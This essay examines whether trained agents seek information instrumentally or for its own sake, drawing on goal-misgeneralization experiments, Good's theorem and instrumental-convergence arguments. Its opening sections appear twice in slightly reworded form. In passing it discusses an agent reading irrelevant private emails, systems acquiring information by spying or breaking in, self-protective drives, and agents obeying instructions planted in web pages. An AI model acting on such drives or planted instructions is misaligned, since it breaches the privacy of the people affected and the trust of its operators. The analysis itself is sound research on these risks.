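# Instrumental and terminal information-seeking in trained agents

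## The question and the terms it needs

Information-seeking is behaviour that reduces an agent's uncertainty about its surroundings, such as exploring a building, opening a file, asking a question, or running a test before committing to a plan. An agent here is any system that observes its surroundings and acts on them. Many artificial agents learn in training to seek information that nobody told them to seek. This behaviour is instrumental when the agent seeks information only because, and only to the extent that, it helps the agent reach some other goal. It is terminal when the agent seeks information for its own sake, and would give something up to get it even if it served no other goal. The two are difficult to tell apart because an agent with almost any goal does better if it gathers some information first.

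A small example shows the difficulty. A trained agent enters a room with two closed doors. A coin toss has decided which door has a prize behind it, and the agent may open only one. A sign on the far wall gives the prize's location, but walking over to it takes a little time. The agent walks over, reads the sign, opens the correct door and takes the prize. An agent that cared only about prizes would do the same.

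Later the agent enters the room again. A new coin toss has decided where the prize is, and the sign is as accurate as before, but the left door is now bolted shut. The agent can open only the right door, which takes no effort, so it should try that door regardless of what is written on the sign. It still walks over and reads the sign.

The second reading has several possible explanations. Perhaps the agent wants to know where the prize is, and would want to know even if it could open neither door. Perhaps reading the sign helped on thousands of earlier visits, and the agent learned a routine that runs whenever a sign is in view. The agent may not have noticed the bolt, or may expect it to come off, in which case it read the sign to get the prize. It may also have wandered over by chance. If opening a door took effort, the sign would still be useful, because bad news would spare the agent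 a pointless attempt. The second visit is a test only if the sign carries non-instrumental information, meaning information that cannot improve any of the agent's later choices, and such cases take some care to build.

### Reward, policy and goal

Reinforcement learning, which shapes many such agents, is training by trial and error. Ady, Shariff and colleagues (2022), in *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have*, set out the standard picture. Time runs in steps. At each step the agent receives an observation and takes an action, and with the observation comes a number, the reward. The learning algorithm adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward over time, usually with a discount on reward that comes late. The quantity to maximise from step t onwards is the return:

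G_t = R_{t+1} + γR_{t+2} + γ²R_{t+3} + …

Here R is the reward at each step, and γ, the discount rate, is at least 0 and less than 1. When γ is 0.9, delaying a reward by ten steps reduces its value to about 35 per cent of what it would have been. The detour to the sign delays the prize and so reduces its discounted value, even if the extra steps carry no penalty.

The agent's policy is the rule that determines what it does next, given what it has observed. In current systems, a neural network usually implements this rule. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end, after which the surroundings reset. Each visit to the room with the doors is an episode.

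Early in training the agent has no good policy, and it has to balance exploiting the actions that have earned the most reward so far against exploring others whose value it does not yet know. The crudest way to explore is to act at random occasionally, which yields information without the agent seeking it. The question of why the agent seeks information arises only with directed exploration, in which it chooses an option because that option is more informative.

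A language-model agent is a program built around a large language model, a neural network trained to predict text. The model writes a search query, a command or a question to its user. The surrounding software runs or sends it, then adds the result to the text the model continues from. The agent's policy is how the network responds to the text so far. Developers typically train the network on a large body of human writing, and often then by reinforcement learning on tasks. A language-model agent is the most practical case of the agent at the sign because it can read a document nobody mentioned.

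If designers rewarded an agent for getting prizes, it doesn't follow that the agent wants prizes. Reward is a signal in the training process, and the trained agent can run without it. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner argues that reward for picking up litter, for example, strengthens whatever subroutines recognised, approached and disposed of the litter. Turner also predicts that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning will not come to value the reward signal itself above all. One can doubt that prediction and still accept that a history of reward leaves open which goal, if any, the agent ended up with.

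Experiments support the modest point. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in a maze. The mouse was rewarded for reaching the cheese, but in most training mazes the cheese was in the top left corner, so going to the cheese and going to the corner took the same moves. After standard training, the mouse behaved as if the corner were its goal when the cheese was elsewhere, unless the cheese had been outside the corner in roughly one in ten training mazes. When the cheese was usually on a dish and the mouse could learn to seek the dish instead, separating the two in about one in a hundred training mazes was enough to prevent the error.

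A third task in the same work is more like the sign example. The mouse collects keys and uses them to open chests, and only opening chests is rewarded. Most training mazes held three keys and ten chests, so nearly every key was worth fetching. The test mazes held ten keys and three chests, so a policy that had learned to fetch keys for their own sake would keep collecting keys it could not use. Standard training again went wrong until about a tenth of the training mazes were like the test mazes. The key is a means to the chest, roughly as the sign is a means to the door, and it accompanied success so regularly in training that the reward was not enough to distinguish "fetch keys because they open chests" from "fetch keys".

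Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove that the wrong goal can survive training whenever the share of cases that distinguish it from the right goal is no larger than the shortfall from perfect performance that training tolerates. The proof doesn't establish how likely this is, but it suggests that training might only weakly discourage needless sign-reading. If one training room in a thousand had a bolted door, an agent that read every sign would lose a few steps in only one episode in a thousand.

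These results concern behaviour, which doesn't settle what an agent values. A mouse that hoards keys acts as if keys were its goal, but this fits equally well with its valuing keys and with its having a key-fetching routine that nothing switches off. The same ambiguity arises in the case of the sign, so we need a third term alongside instrumental and terminal. Cached information-seeking is gathering information because doing so helped in training, without valuing the information or considering its present use. Similarly, a commuter driving to the beach on a day off might take the usual turning to the office out of habit, without any fondness for the office.

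An instrumental seeker that understands the bolt walks past the sign. A terminal seeker reads the sign if the walk is short enough. It may want the prize just as much as an instrumental seeker, since an agent can have more than one end. A cached seeker reads the sign because the room looks like rooms where reading helped it get the prize. One agent can also be a mixture of these, following a routine in familiar rooms and working out what to do in unfamiliar ones.

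### Three uses of "intrinsic"

Much of the literature on curious machines describes reward or motivation as "intrinsic", a word with three meanings that are easy to confuse.

In reinforcement learning, "intrinsic" describes where a reward comes from. The extrinsic reward is the training signal for the task itself. An intrinsic reward, as Ady and colleagues explain, is part of the agent's own learning algorithm, and the designers either add it to the extrinsic reward or use it alone. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, specifies that the algorithm computes the intrinsic reward only from what the agent observes during its lifetime, without access to hidden properties of the environment. Designers usually combine the two rewards in a weighted sum, r = αr_int + βr_ext, and choose the weights α and β. An intrinsic reward for novelty, surprise or reduced uncertainty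 is also called an exploration bonus.

Some intrinsic rewards are unrelated to curiosity. Belikov also discusses empowerment, which measures how much an agent's choice of action can determine what happens next. On a small grid where the agent can move in four directions, a central square with four open neighbours scores 2 bits, the maximum for a choice among four moves. An agent rewarded for empowerment would favour open squares over dead ends, whether or not it had anything left to learn there.

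Psychologists use "intrinsic" to describe the reason for an activity. The Center for Self-Determination Theory's *Intrinsic Motivation* describes behaviour as intrinsically motivated when its main reward is interest or enjoyment inseparable from the activity. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2022) repeats the standard example of one student who does mathematics homework because it is interesting and a classmate who does it for the grade. The paper adds that a motive can be internal without being intrinsic. Hunger is internal, but a hungry animal searches in order to get food. Similarly, a child who does homework with a future job in mind needs no outside pressure, but the motive is still extrinsic. The psychological definition also depends on enjoyment, and whether a trained network enjoys anything is a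 separate and much harder question.

In ethics, a thing has intrinsic value if it is valuable for its own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) introduces the idea by asking why it is good to help people in need. One answer is that it is good for their needs to be met, which in turn may be good because it pleases them. Such explanations eventually reach something whose goodness does not derive from the goodness of anything else, and that thing is intrinsically good. William Frankena's well-known list of intrinsic goods includes knowledge and understanding. But intrinsic value concerns what is actually good, and an agent could pursue as an end something of no value to anyone. Philosophers also dispute whether valuing a thing as an end is the same as valuing it for its internal properties, which is a topic for the fuller account of ends.

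The three uses do not always coincide in practice. Designers can train an agent with an exploration bonus and get one that seeks information only when it helps, because the bonus helped it learn a competent policy early in training. They can also train with extrinsic reward alone and get an agent that values information as an end, much as the mouse came to act as if it valued keys. An intrinsic reward in training is therefore only some evidence about the agent's ends. The EA Forum's *Intrinsic vs. instrumental value* gives "terminal" as another name for intrinsic value, and this name is less ambiguous because nobody uses it for a component of a learning algorithm.

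### Soares on curiosity

"Curiosity" has a similar problem. In *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* (2023), Nate Soares, a researcher on the risks of advanced AI, argues against an inference many people find natural, that a capable AI will care about curiosity as people do because it has to be curious to learn. He distinguishes three meanings of the word. Curiosity can mean a set of behaviours useful for working out how the world is, such as noticing a surprise and pursuing it until an explanation turns up. It can mean the drive that evolved in humans and produces those behaviours. It can also mean something people care about as an end, part of what makes a life enjoyable. A capable AI will probably need the behaviours, but this doesn't imply that it will have the drive or care about curiosity as an end, because other mechanisms could produce the same behaviours.

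Soares draws the parallel with survival. A machine sent to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid trucks, because it can't fetch the coffee if it is wrecked. It can work that out and act on it without any instinct for self-preservation.

*Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a mind relying on calculation could still make the discoveries that curiosity makes by luck, such as finding buried treasure by poking at an odd patch of soil for no reason. The mind could learn from past cases that investigating oddities is sometimes useful for non-obvious reasons, and set aside some effort for it on that ground alone. I think this argument succeeds, but it makes the sign harder to interpret.

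## The question and the terms it needs

Information-seeking is behaviour that reduces an agent's uncertainty about its surroundings, such as exploring a building, opening a file, asking a question, or running a test before committing to a plan. An agent here is any system that observes its surroundings and acts on them. Many artificial agents learn in training to seek information that nobody told them to seek. This behaviour is instrumental when the agent seeks information because, and only as far as, it helps the agent reach some other goal. It is terminal when the agent seeks information as an end in itself, and would still put effort into getting it if it served no other goal. The two are difficult to tell apart because an agent with almost any goal does better if it gathers some information first.

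A small example shows the difficulty. A trained agent enters a room with two closed doors and may open either one, but not both. A coin toss has decided which door has a prize behind it. A sign on the far wall gives the prize's location, but walking over to it takes a little time. The agent walks over, reads the sign, opens the correct door and takes the prize. An agent that cared only about prizes would do the same.

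Later the agent enters the room again. A new coin toss has decided where the prize is, and the sign is as accurate as before, but the left door is now bolted shut. The agent can open only the right door. Opening it takes no effort, so the agent should try it whatever the sign says, but it still walks over and reads the sign.

The second reading has several possible explanations. Perhaps the agent wants to know where the prize is, and would want to know even if it could open neither door. Perhaps reading the sign helped on thousands of earlier visits, and the agent now reads any sign it sees out of habit. It may not have registered the bolt, or may expect the bolt to come off, in which case it read the sign for the sake of the prize after all. It may also have wandered over by chance. If opening a door took effort, the sign would still be useful, because bad news would save the agent that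 effort. The second visit is a test only if the sign carries non-instrumental information, meaning information that cannot improve any of the agent's later choices, and such cases take care to build.

### Reward, policy and goal

Reinforcement learning, which shapes many such agents, is training by trial and error. Ady, Shariff and colleagues (2022), in *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have*, set out the standard picture. Time runs in steps. At each step the agent receives an observation and takes an action, and with the observation comes a number, the reward. The learning algorithm adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward over time, usually with a discount on reward that comes late. The quantity to maximise from step t onwards is the return:

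G_t = R_{t+1} + γR_{t+2} + γ²R_{t+3} + …

Here R is the reward at each step, and γ, the discount rate, is at least 0 and less than 1. With γ at 0.9, a reward counts for about 35 per cent as much if it arrives ten steps later. The detour to the sign delays the prize, so it makes the prize count for less even if the detour itself carries no penalty.

The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action based on what it has observed. In current systems, a neural network usually implements this rule. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end, after which the surroundings reset. Each visit to the room with the doors is an episode.

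Early in training, the agent has no good policy and has to balance exploiting the actions that have brought the most reward so far against exploring others whose value it does not yet know. The simplest way to explore is to act at random occasionally, which yields information without the agent seeking it. Directed exploration, which means choosing an option because it is more informative, raises the question of motive.

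A language-model agent is a program built around a large language model, a neural network trained to predict text. The model writes a search query, a command or a question to its user, and the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result as more text for the model to continue from. The agent's policy is how the network responds to the text so far. Developers typically train the network on a huge body of human writing, then often by reinforcement learning on tasks. Such an agent can read a document that nobody told it about, which makes it the most practical case of the agent at the sign.

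An agent rewarded for getting prizes does not necessarily want prizes. Reward is a signal in the training process, and the trained agent can run without it. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argues that reward for picking up litter, for example, strengthens whatever subroutines recognised, approached and disposed of the litter. Turner also predicts that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning will not come to value the reward signal itself above all. One can doubt that prediction and still accept the more modest point that a history of reward leaves open which goal, if any, the agent ended up with.

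Experiments support the modest point. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in a maze. The reward was for reaching the cheese, but in most training mazes the cheese was in the top left corner, so going to the cheese and going to the corner required the same moves. Under standard training, the mouse acted as if the corner were its goal when the cheese was elsewhere, unless the cheese had been away from the corner in roughly one in ten training mazes. In another version, the cheese usually sat on a dish, and separating the two in about one in a hundred training mazes was enough to prevent the mouse from treating the dish as its goal.

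Another task in the same work is a closer parallel to the sign. The mouse collects keys and uses them to open chests, and only opening chests is rewarded. Training mazes mostly held three keys and ten chests, so nearly every key was worth fetching. The test mazes held ten keys and three chests, so a policy that had learned to seek keys for their own sake would keep collecting keys it could not use. Standard training again went wrong until about a tenth of the training mazes had more keys than chests. The key is related to the chest roughly as the sign is to the door. Fetching keys accompanied success so regularly in training that the reward could not distinguish a policy that fetched keys to open chests from one that simply fetched keys.

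Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove that the wrong goal can survive training whenever the share of training cases that distinguish it from the intended goal is no larger than the shortfall from perfect performance that training tolerates. The proof doesn't establish how likely this is, but it suggests that training might put little pressure on an agent to stop reading signs it doesn't need. If one training room in a thousand had a bolted door, an agent that read every sign would waste a few steps in only one episode in a thousand.

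These results concern behaviour. A mouse that hoards keys acts as if keys were its goal, but this is equally compatible with valuing keys and with running a key-fetching routine that nothing switches off. The same ambiguity arises in the case of the sign, so we need a third term besides instrumental and terminal. Cached information-seeking is gathering information because doing so led to reward in training, without valuing the information or considering its present use. Similarly, a commuter who means to drive to the beach on a day off may take the usual turn to the office out of habit, without being fond of the office.

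So an instrumental seeker that understands the bolt walks past the sign. A terminal seeker reads the sign if the walk is short enough. It may want the prize just as much as the instrumental seeker, since an agent can have more than one end. A cached seeker reads the sign because the room looks like rooms where reading led to reward. One agent can also be a mixture, following a routine in familiar rooms and calculating in unfamiliar ones.

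### Three uses of "intrinsic"

Much of the literature on curious machines discusses "intrinsic" reward or motivation, and "intrinsic" has three meanings that are easy to confuse.

In reinforcement learning, "intrinsic" describes where a reward comes from. The extrinsic reward is the training signal for the task itself. An intrinsic reward, as Ady and colleagues explain, is part of the agent's own learning algorithm, and designers either add it to the extrinsic reward or use it alone. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, specifies that the algorithm computes this reward only from what the agent observes during its lifetime, without access to hidden properties of the environment. Designers usually combine the two rewards in a weighted sum, r = αr_int + βr_ext, and choose the weights α and β. When the intrinsic part rewards novelty, surprise or reduced uncertainty,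 a plainer name for it is an exploration bonus.

Some intrinsic rewards are unrelated to curiosity. Belikov also discusses empowerment, which measures how much an agent's choice of action can determine what happens next. On a grid where the agent can move in four directions, a square with four open neighbours scores 2 bits, the maximum for a choice among four moves. An agent trained on this reward would favour open squares over dead ends even if it had nothing left to learn there.

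Psychologists use "intrinsic" to describe the reason for an activity. The Center for Self-Determination Theory's *Intrinsic Motivation* describes behaviour as intrinsically motivated when its main reward is the interest or enjoyment inseparable from the activity. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2022) gives the standard example of one student who does mathematics homework because it is interesting and another who does it for the grade. The paper adds that a motive can be internal without being intrinsic. Hunger arises inside the animal, but the animal searches in order to get food. A child who does homework with a future job in mind needs no prodding from outside, but the motive is still extrinsic. The psychological definition also depends on enjoyment, and whether a trained network enjoys anything is a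 separate and much harder question.

In ethics, intrinsic value is the value a thing has for its own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) introduces the idea by asking why it is good to help people in need. One answer is that it is good that they get what they need, and that may be good because it pleases them. Eventually the answers run out, and whatever comes last is good without deriving its goodness from anything else. William Frankena's long list of such goods includes knowledge and understanding. But intrinsic value concerns what is actually good, and an agent could pursue as an end something of no value to anyone. *A Distinction in Value* (Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen, 1999) also reports that some philosophers think a thing can be valuable as an end without owing that value to its internal properties, which makes the word "intrinsic"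 even less suitable.

The three uses do not always coincide in practice. Designers could train an agent with an exploration bonus and end up with one that seeks information only when it helps, because the bonus helped it learn a competent policy early in training. They could also train with extrinsic reward alone and end up with an agent that values information as an end, much as the mouse came to act as if it valued keys. An intrinsic reward in training is therefore only some evidence about the agent's ends. The EA Forum's *Intrinsic vs. instrumental value* gives "terminal" as another name for the ethical notion, and this term has the advantage of not also naming a component of a learning algorithm.

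### Soares on curiosity

"Curiosity" has a similar problem. In *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* (2023), Nate Soares, a researcher on the risks of advanced AI, separates three meanings of the word. It can mean a set of behaviours useful for working out how the world is, such as noticing a surprise and investigating it until an explanation turns up. It can mean the drive that evolution gave humans to produce those behaviours. It can also mean something people care about as an end, as part of what makes life fun. A capable AI will probably need the behaviours, but mechanisms other than the drive or the caring could produce them. Soares therefore rejects an inference that many people find natural, that an AI has to be curious in order to learn and so a capable AI will care about curiosity as people do.

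Soares draws a parallel with survival. A machine sent to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid trucks, since it can't fetch the coffee if one wrecks it. It can work that out and act on it without any instinct for self-preservation.

*Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a mind could use calculation to make the kind of discoveries that curiosity makes by luck, such as finding buried treasure by poking at an odd patch of soil. It could learn from past cases that oddities sometimes prove useful for non-obvious reasons, and set aside some effort to investigate them on that ground alone. The argument is good, but it makes the sign harder to interpret, because an agent might read something with no particular use in mind, as a sound general policy, and still be an instrumental seeker.

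One reader of Soares's essay objected that a superintelligent system may be able to arrive at curious behaviour through planning, but that a system that is not yet superintelligent cannot, and that a built-in drive is a very effective way to get it to superintelligence. Another described an agent that has learned to adapt as well as possible within each episode. It looks curious to a casual observer, but it places no intrinsic value on information and doesn't investigate in some cases where the observer would expect it to. The supplement itself allows that language models may have picked up some instrumental strategies as terminal values, as humans did. Soares's argument therefore implies that we can't infer from curious behaviour that an agent values curiosity as an end, but it leaves open whether a particular course of training produces curiosity as a means or as an end.

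### Why the answer matters

Instrumental and terminal seekers can behave alike while information is useful, but they behave differently once it isn't. Suppose a language-model agent is repairing a company's billing software and finds a folder of staff emails. If it seeks information only for the repair, it has no reason to open the folder once it can tell that the emails are irrelevant to the fault, and its operators can prevent other searches by supplying the facts it lacks. A terminal seeker would still want to read the emails even if it knew they were irrelevant and had every fact the repair required. It would give up some working time to read them, and perhaps some of its operators' trust, depending on how strongly it valued their contents. A cached seeker might also open the folder, but the remedy would be more training on cases in which reading is useless.

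Instrumental seeking can still be unsafe. If the emails would help with the repair, an agent that seeks information instrumentally has a reason to read them, even if they are private.

The answer also matters for a hope Soares often hears, that a curious AI would keep people around because there is so much to learn about humanity. The hope depends on the AI valuing information as an end. Soares thinks it fails even then, because keeping humans around is not the most efficient way to satisfy a drive for discovery.

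## Why almost any goal gives an agent a reason to seek information

An agent that cares only about the prize still has a reason to read the sign, and simple arithmetic shows how strong that reason is. The value of information is the expected gain, measured by the agent's other goals, from choosing after learning something rather than before. Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) defines this value for formal models as what an agent can expect if it decides optimally with the information, minus what it can expect if it decides optimally without it.

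### What the sign is worth

Suppose the prize is worth 10 to the agent, both doors are equally likely to hide it, and walking to the sign subtracts 1 from the agent's total. If the agent opens a door straight away, it finds the prize half the time, for an expected value of 5. If it reads the sign first, it always finds the prize and ends up with 10 − 1 = 9. The information is therefore worth 5 before subtracting the walk and 4 after.

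Suppose instead that the agent glimpsed something on its way in and is 95 per cent confident that the prize is on the left. Opening the left door straight away now brings an expected 9.5, while reading the sign first still brings 9. The information adds only 0.5, which is less than the 1 lost by walking to the sign. With that loss, the agent should read the sign only if it is less than 90 per cent confident in the likelier door.

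With the left door bolted, the agent opens the right door wherever the sign points. It expects 5 with or without the information, so the sign is worth 0, and an agent that walks over to it ends up with 4. If opening the right door subtracts 3 from the agent's total, the agent expects 5 − 3 = 2 from opening it without reading the sign. An agent that has read the sign opens the door only when the prize is there, which happens half the time, so it expects half of 10 − 3, or 3.5. The sign is then worth 1.5, which is more than the 1 the agent loses by walking to it. The walk is worthwhile whenever opening the door subtracts more than 2 and less than 8.

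The value of information also depends on how many choices the agent has left. Suppose it chooses repeatedly between a familiar option that always gives a reward of 0.6 and an untried one that is equally likely to give 1 every time or 0 every time. With one choice left, the agent should take the familiar option, because the untried one gives only 0.5 on average. With two choices left, it should start with the untried option. If that gives 1, the agent stays with it and collects 2 in total. If it gives 0, the agent switches to the familiar option and collects 0.6. The average total is 1.3, compared with 1.2 for taking the familiar option twice.

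With n choices left, trying the unknown option first gives an expected total of 0.8n − 0.3, and never trying it gives 0.6n, so over ten choices the totals are 7.7 and 6. Discounting makes trying it less worthwhile, because the gain comes a step after the loss. With two choices left, trying it is better only if the discount factor γ is above 0.5. In each case the agent gives up an expected 0.1 on its first choice to learn about the unknown option. An onlooker could easily mistake this for a taste for novelty, but the agent would not do it on its last choice, when it could no longer use what it learned.

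### Good's theorem

The doors illustrate a general result. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a short proof that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision. The philosopher Brian Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, sets it out for an agent that has several possible acts A_j, does not know which of several states K_i the world is in, and could run a free experiment with possible results e_k. U(A_j, K_i) is the utility of an act in a state, meaning how good the outcome is by the agent's own goals. Now write

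g(k, j) = Σ_i Pr(K_i) Pr(e_k | K_i) U(A_j, K_i)

for the part of act A_j's expected utility that comes from cases in which the experiment has result e_k. An agent that chooses now has to settle on one act for all these cases, so the most it can expect is

max_j Σ_k g(k, j).

An agent that waits can pick the best act for each result separately, and expects

Σ_k max_j g(k, j).

The second quantity is at least as large as the first, because the agent that waits could always ignore the result and do what it would have done anyway. In other words, the expectation of a maximum is at least the maximum of the expectations. The two are equal only when a single act is at least as good as every other whatever the result. For the doors, with the walk to the sign free, the values of g are:

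| | Open left | Open right | Best act for this result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign points left | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Sign points right | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 5 | 5 | 10 |

Choosing now brings 5, the larger of the first two totals, and choosing after reading brings 10. The bolt removes the "open left" column, and the agent then gets 5 either way.

Good claimed little originality for the theorem. The statistician L. J. Savage had proved a form of it in 1954, and Skyrms reports that the philosopher Frank Ramsey sketched a version in two manuscript pages in the 1920s. Ramsey's version uses a graph of the prize the agent can expect from its best choice, plotted against its probability that the prize is on the left. The graph is a V, with a height of 10 at either end and 5 in the middle. An agent at even odds starts at the bottom, and learning something moves it to one side or the other. If the agent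 trusts what it is about to learn, it expects its new probability to equal, on average, its current one. Because the graph bends upwards, the average height of the points it might move to is never below the height of its starting point.

The same reasoning applies to information that leaves the agent uncertain. If a blurred glimpse of the sign would leave the agent 70 per cent confident in one door or the other, it would expect 7 after the glimpse, a gain of 2. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, proved the general result for agents that update on uncertain evidence. Skyrms showed that the theorem requires very few assumptions about how the agent learns, provided that the agent regards the coming change in its beliefs as legitimate learning.

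The argument depends on several assumptions, which Skyrms illustrates with examples. Running the experiment must not change the thing under study. In an Abbott and Costello film, Costello has to keep a match dry and tests it by lighting it, which uses it up. The agent must also expect to learn properly from the result. A prisoner who knows that his captor will make him believe the opposite of whatever the experiment shows should not want to see the result. Finally, the agent must expect to act sensibly on what it learns, unlike a compulsive loser who draws the right conclusion and then picks the worst option. Trained agents can fail these conditions. For example, a language-model agent that tends to obey instructions planted in web pages may serve its goal better by not opening some pages.

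### Comparing one source of information with another

Good's theorem compares having some information with having none. In the early 1950s the statistician David Blackwell proved a theorem that compares two experiments. The first is at least as valuable as the second to every agent, whatever its goals and prior beliefs, exactly when adding noise to the first can reproduce the second. Suppose a second sign points to the correct door only 80 per cent of the time. Anyone who can see the perfect sign can imitate the second one by copying the perfect sign's arrow and reversing it at random one time in five. Someone with the better experiment can therefore always do as well as someone with the worse one, by adding the noise and then acting as the other person would. The converse, which is harder to prove, is that if no such noise exists, the second experiment is worth more to some agent in some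 decision.

The 80 per cent sign is worth 3 to the agent at even odds, compared with 5 for the perfect sign. It is worth nothing to the agent that is already 95 per cent confident in the left door, because even if the sign pointed right, that agent should still be about 83 per cent confident in the left door and would open it anyway.

When two sources differ in subject as well as clarity, as most do, Blackwell's condition usually fails in both directions. Neither a floor plan nor a staff rota is a noisy copy of the other, so an agent that has to find a room and an agent that has to find a person will rank them differently. Agents can disagree about which document to read even if they all agree that a clear copy of a document is at least as useful as a smudged one. Christian Tarsney reaches a similar conclusion about power in *Will Artificial Agents Pursue Power by Default?* (2025). Tarsney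 argues that the idea that power is useful for many goals has some truth in it but may predict little, because one cannot always rank an agent's options by power without knowing something substantial about its goals.

### Planning over beliefs

An agent that acts many times has to weigh what it will learn from each action against what the action pays, and it can do this without any special motive to explore. Its belief state is the set of probabilities it assigns to the possible states of its environment, given what it has seen. Let V_n(b) be the most it can expect to collect from belief state b with n choices left. Then

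V_n(b) = max_a [ r(b, a) + γ Σ_o Pr(o | b, a) V_{n−1}(b′) ]

where r(b, a) is the immediate reward that the agent expects from action a, o is what it might observe afterwards, and b′ is the belief state it would then be in.

This equation includes no reward for information itself. Learning benefits the agent only because some belief states allow better choices than others, and V_{n−1} reflects this. Suppose the agent again has a familiar option and an untried one, with two choices left and no discounting. Its last choice will be worth 1 if it knows that the untried option gives 1, and 0.6 if it knows that the option gives 0 or still knows nothing. Taking the familiar option first is therefore worth 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2. Trying the other first is worth 0.5 in expected immediate reward, plus the average of 1 and 0.6 for the last choice, for a total of 1.3. These match the earlier totals, and the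 agent explores because the plan that begins with exploring has the highest expected total reward.

Exact planning of this kind quickly becomes impractical. With ten possible actions and ten possible observations at each step, a plan five steps deep has ten billion branches. Real agents have to approximate, and designers sometimes add an exploration bonus because the approximations explore too little. The equation still shows that, in principle, an agent can explore as thoroughly as its goals warrant without wanting information for its own sake.

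### The convergence argument

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue some of the same means. Knowledge plays a smaller part in its two standard sources than one might expect.

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. These include drives to improve themselves, to protect themselves, and to acquire resources and use them efficiently. He doesn't list a general drive to know things, but he does list a similar one, which is that goal-seeking systems will be driven to model their own operation. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, explains why. A change to a system's own software affects its whole future. A faster algorithm helps it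 from then on, but a change that subtly alters its goals could make it work against its present ones from then on. A system with almost any goal therefore has reason to study itself in detail before it alters anything.

Later in *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) treats information about the rest of the world as one resource among others. Omohundro imagines a chess robot that wants only to win games against good players, and says it would want money for chess books and tutors. Systems in general, Omohundro adds, will want to acquire information by trading, spying, breaking in or building better sensors. The paper also describes an exploration drive, but its purpose is to find resources, preferably before anyone else does.

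Bostrom's version of the thesis is that certain things would raise an agent's chances of achieving its goal across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He discusses information under cognitive enhancement, arguing that better reasoning improves an agent's decisions and that, for similar reasons, agents will tend to value many kinds of information instrumentally. The rest of that passage is mostly about exceptions.

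Put together, and applied only to information, the argument has four premises:

1. The agent has a goal, and chooses actions by how well it expects them to serve that goal.
2. It is uncertain about something that affects which action would serve the goal best.
3. It can learn about that thing for less than the information is worth to it.
4. It can tell that this is so.

If all four hold, the agent has a reason to get the information. The convergence claim is that they hold for most goals in most situations a capable agent will meet. Good's theorem supports the step from the premises to the conclusion, so the argument is as strong as its premises.

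Omohundro defends the first premise with a result from economics: an agent that does not behave as if it were maximising expected utility can lose resources without gaining anything it values. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could travel between them endlessly, with a rival charging for each trip. Omohundro concludes that self-improving systems will remove such flaws. Bostrom doubts that the pressure to do so is this general, since an agent that doesn't expect to meet anyone who will exploit its inconsistencies loses little by keeping them. The premise is even less secure for today's trained agents. A cached seeker gathers information without weighing its use, so the argument does not explain its behaviour, even when an expected-utility maximiser would do the same thing.

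The second premise is nearly always true, even of agents with modest goals. Bostrom gives the example of an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep checking that there are 32 and that each meets the specification. Each check is worth less than the one before, but as long as the agent has nothing better to do, a small remaining doubt is enough to justify another. So an agent may keep seeking information even after it has completed its goal.

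### What information costs

Most of the exceptions involve the third premise. Acquiring, storing and processing information takes time and effort, and Bostrom points out that an agent may on balance prefer to know less. An agent with reliable expert advice may have little use for knowledge of its own. A sea squirt larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself, and then digests part of its brain, which it no longer needs as much.

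In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow distinguishes the claim that having something would be useful to an agent from the claim that it is rational for the agent to pursue it. Being a billionaire would help most people achieve their ends, but few try to become one, because the attempt would take too much time and would probably fail. Similarly, an agent that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to improve its mind first, since that would delay the delivery.

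The room with the doors shows how the two claims differ. When the agent is 95 per cent confident, reading the sign raises its chance of getting the prize from 95 per cent to 100, but lowers its expected utility from 9.5 to 9, so the agent shouldn't read it. But on one natural reading of Bostrom's thesis, a thing is worth pursuing if it raises the chances of success, which implies that the agent should read the sign. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* makes the related point that such arguments need an account of what it is to "promote" a goal. For information, expected utility provides one, once it includes what the agent gives up to get the information.

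People who defend the convergence thesis sometimes reply that a very capable agent would lose little by gathering information. Gallow answers that what counts as a loss depends on what the agent wants, so this reply already assumes something about its desires. That is right as far as it goes, and an agent might simply dislike searching. But much of the loss comes from delay, and an agent that reads a thousand pages a second loses less of whatever it wants by reading one more. Reducing these losses would make more information worth gathering for most goals, though useless facts would have no value even if gathering them involved no loss.

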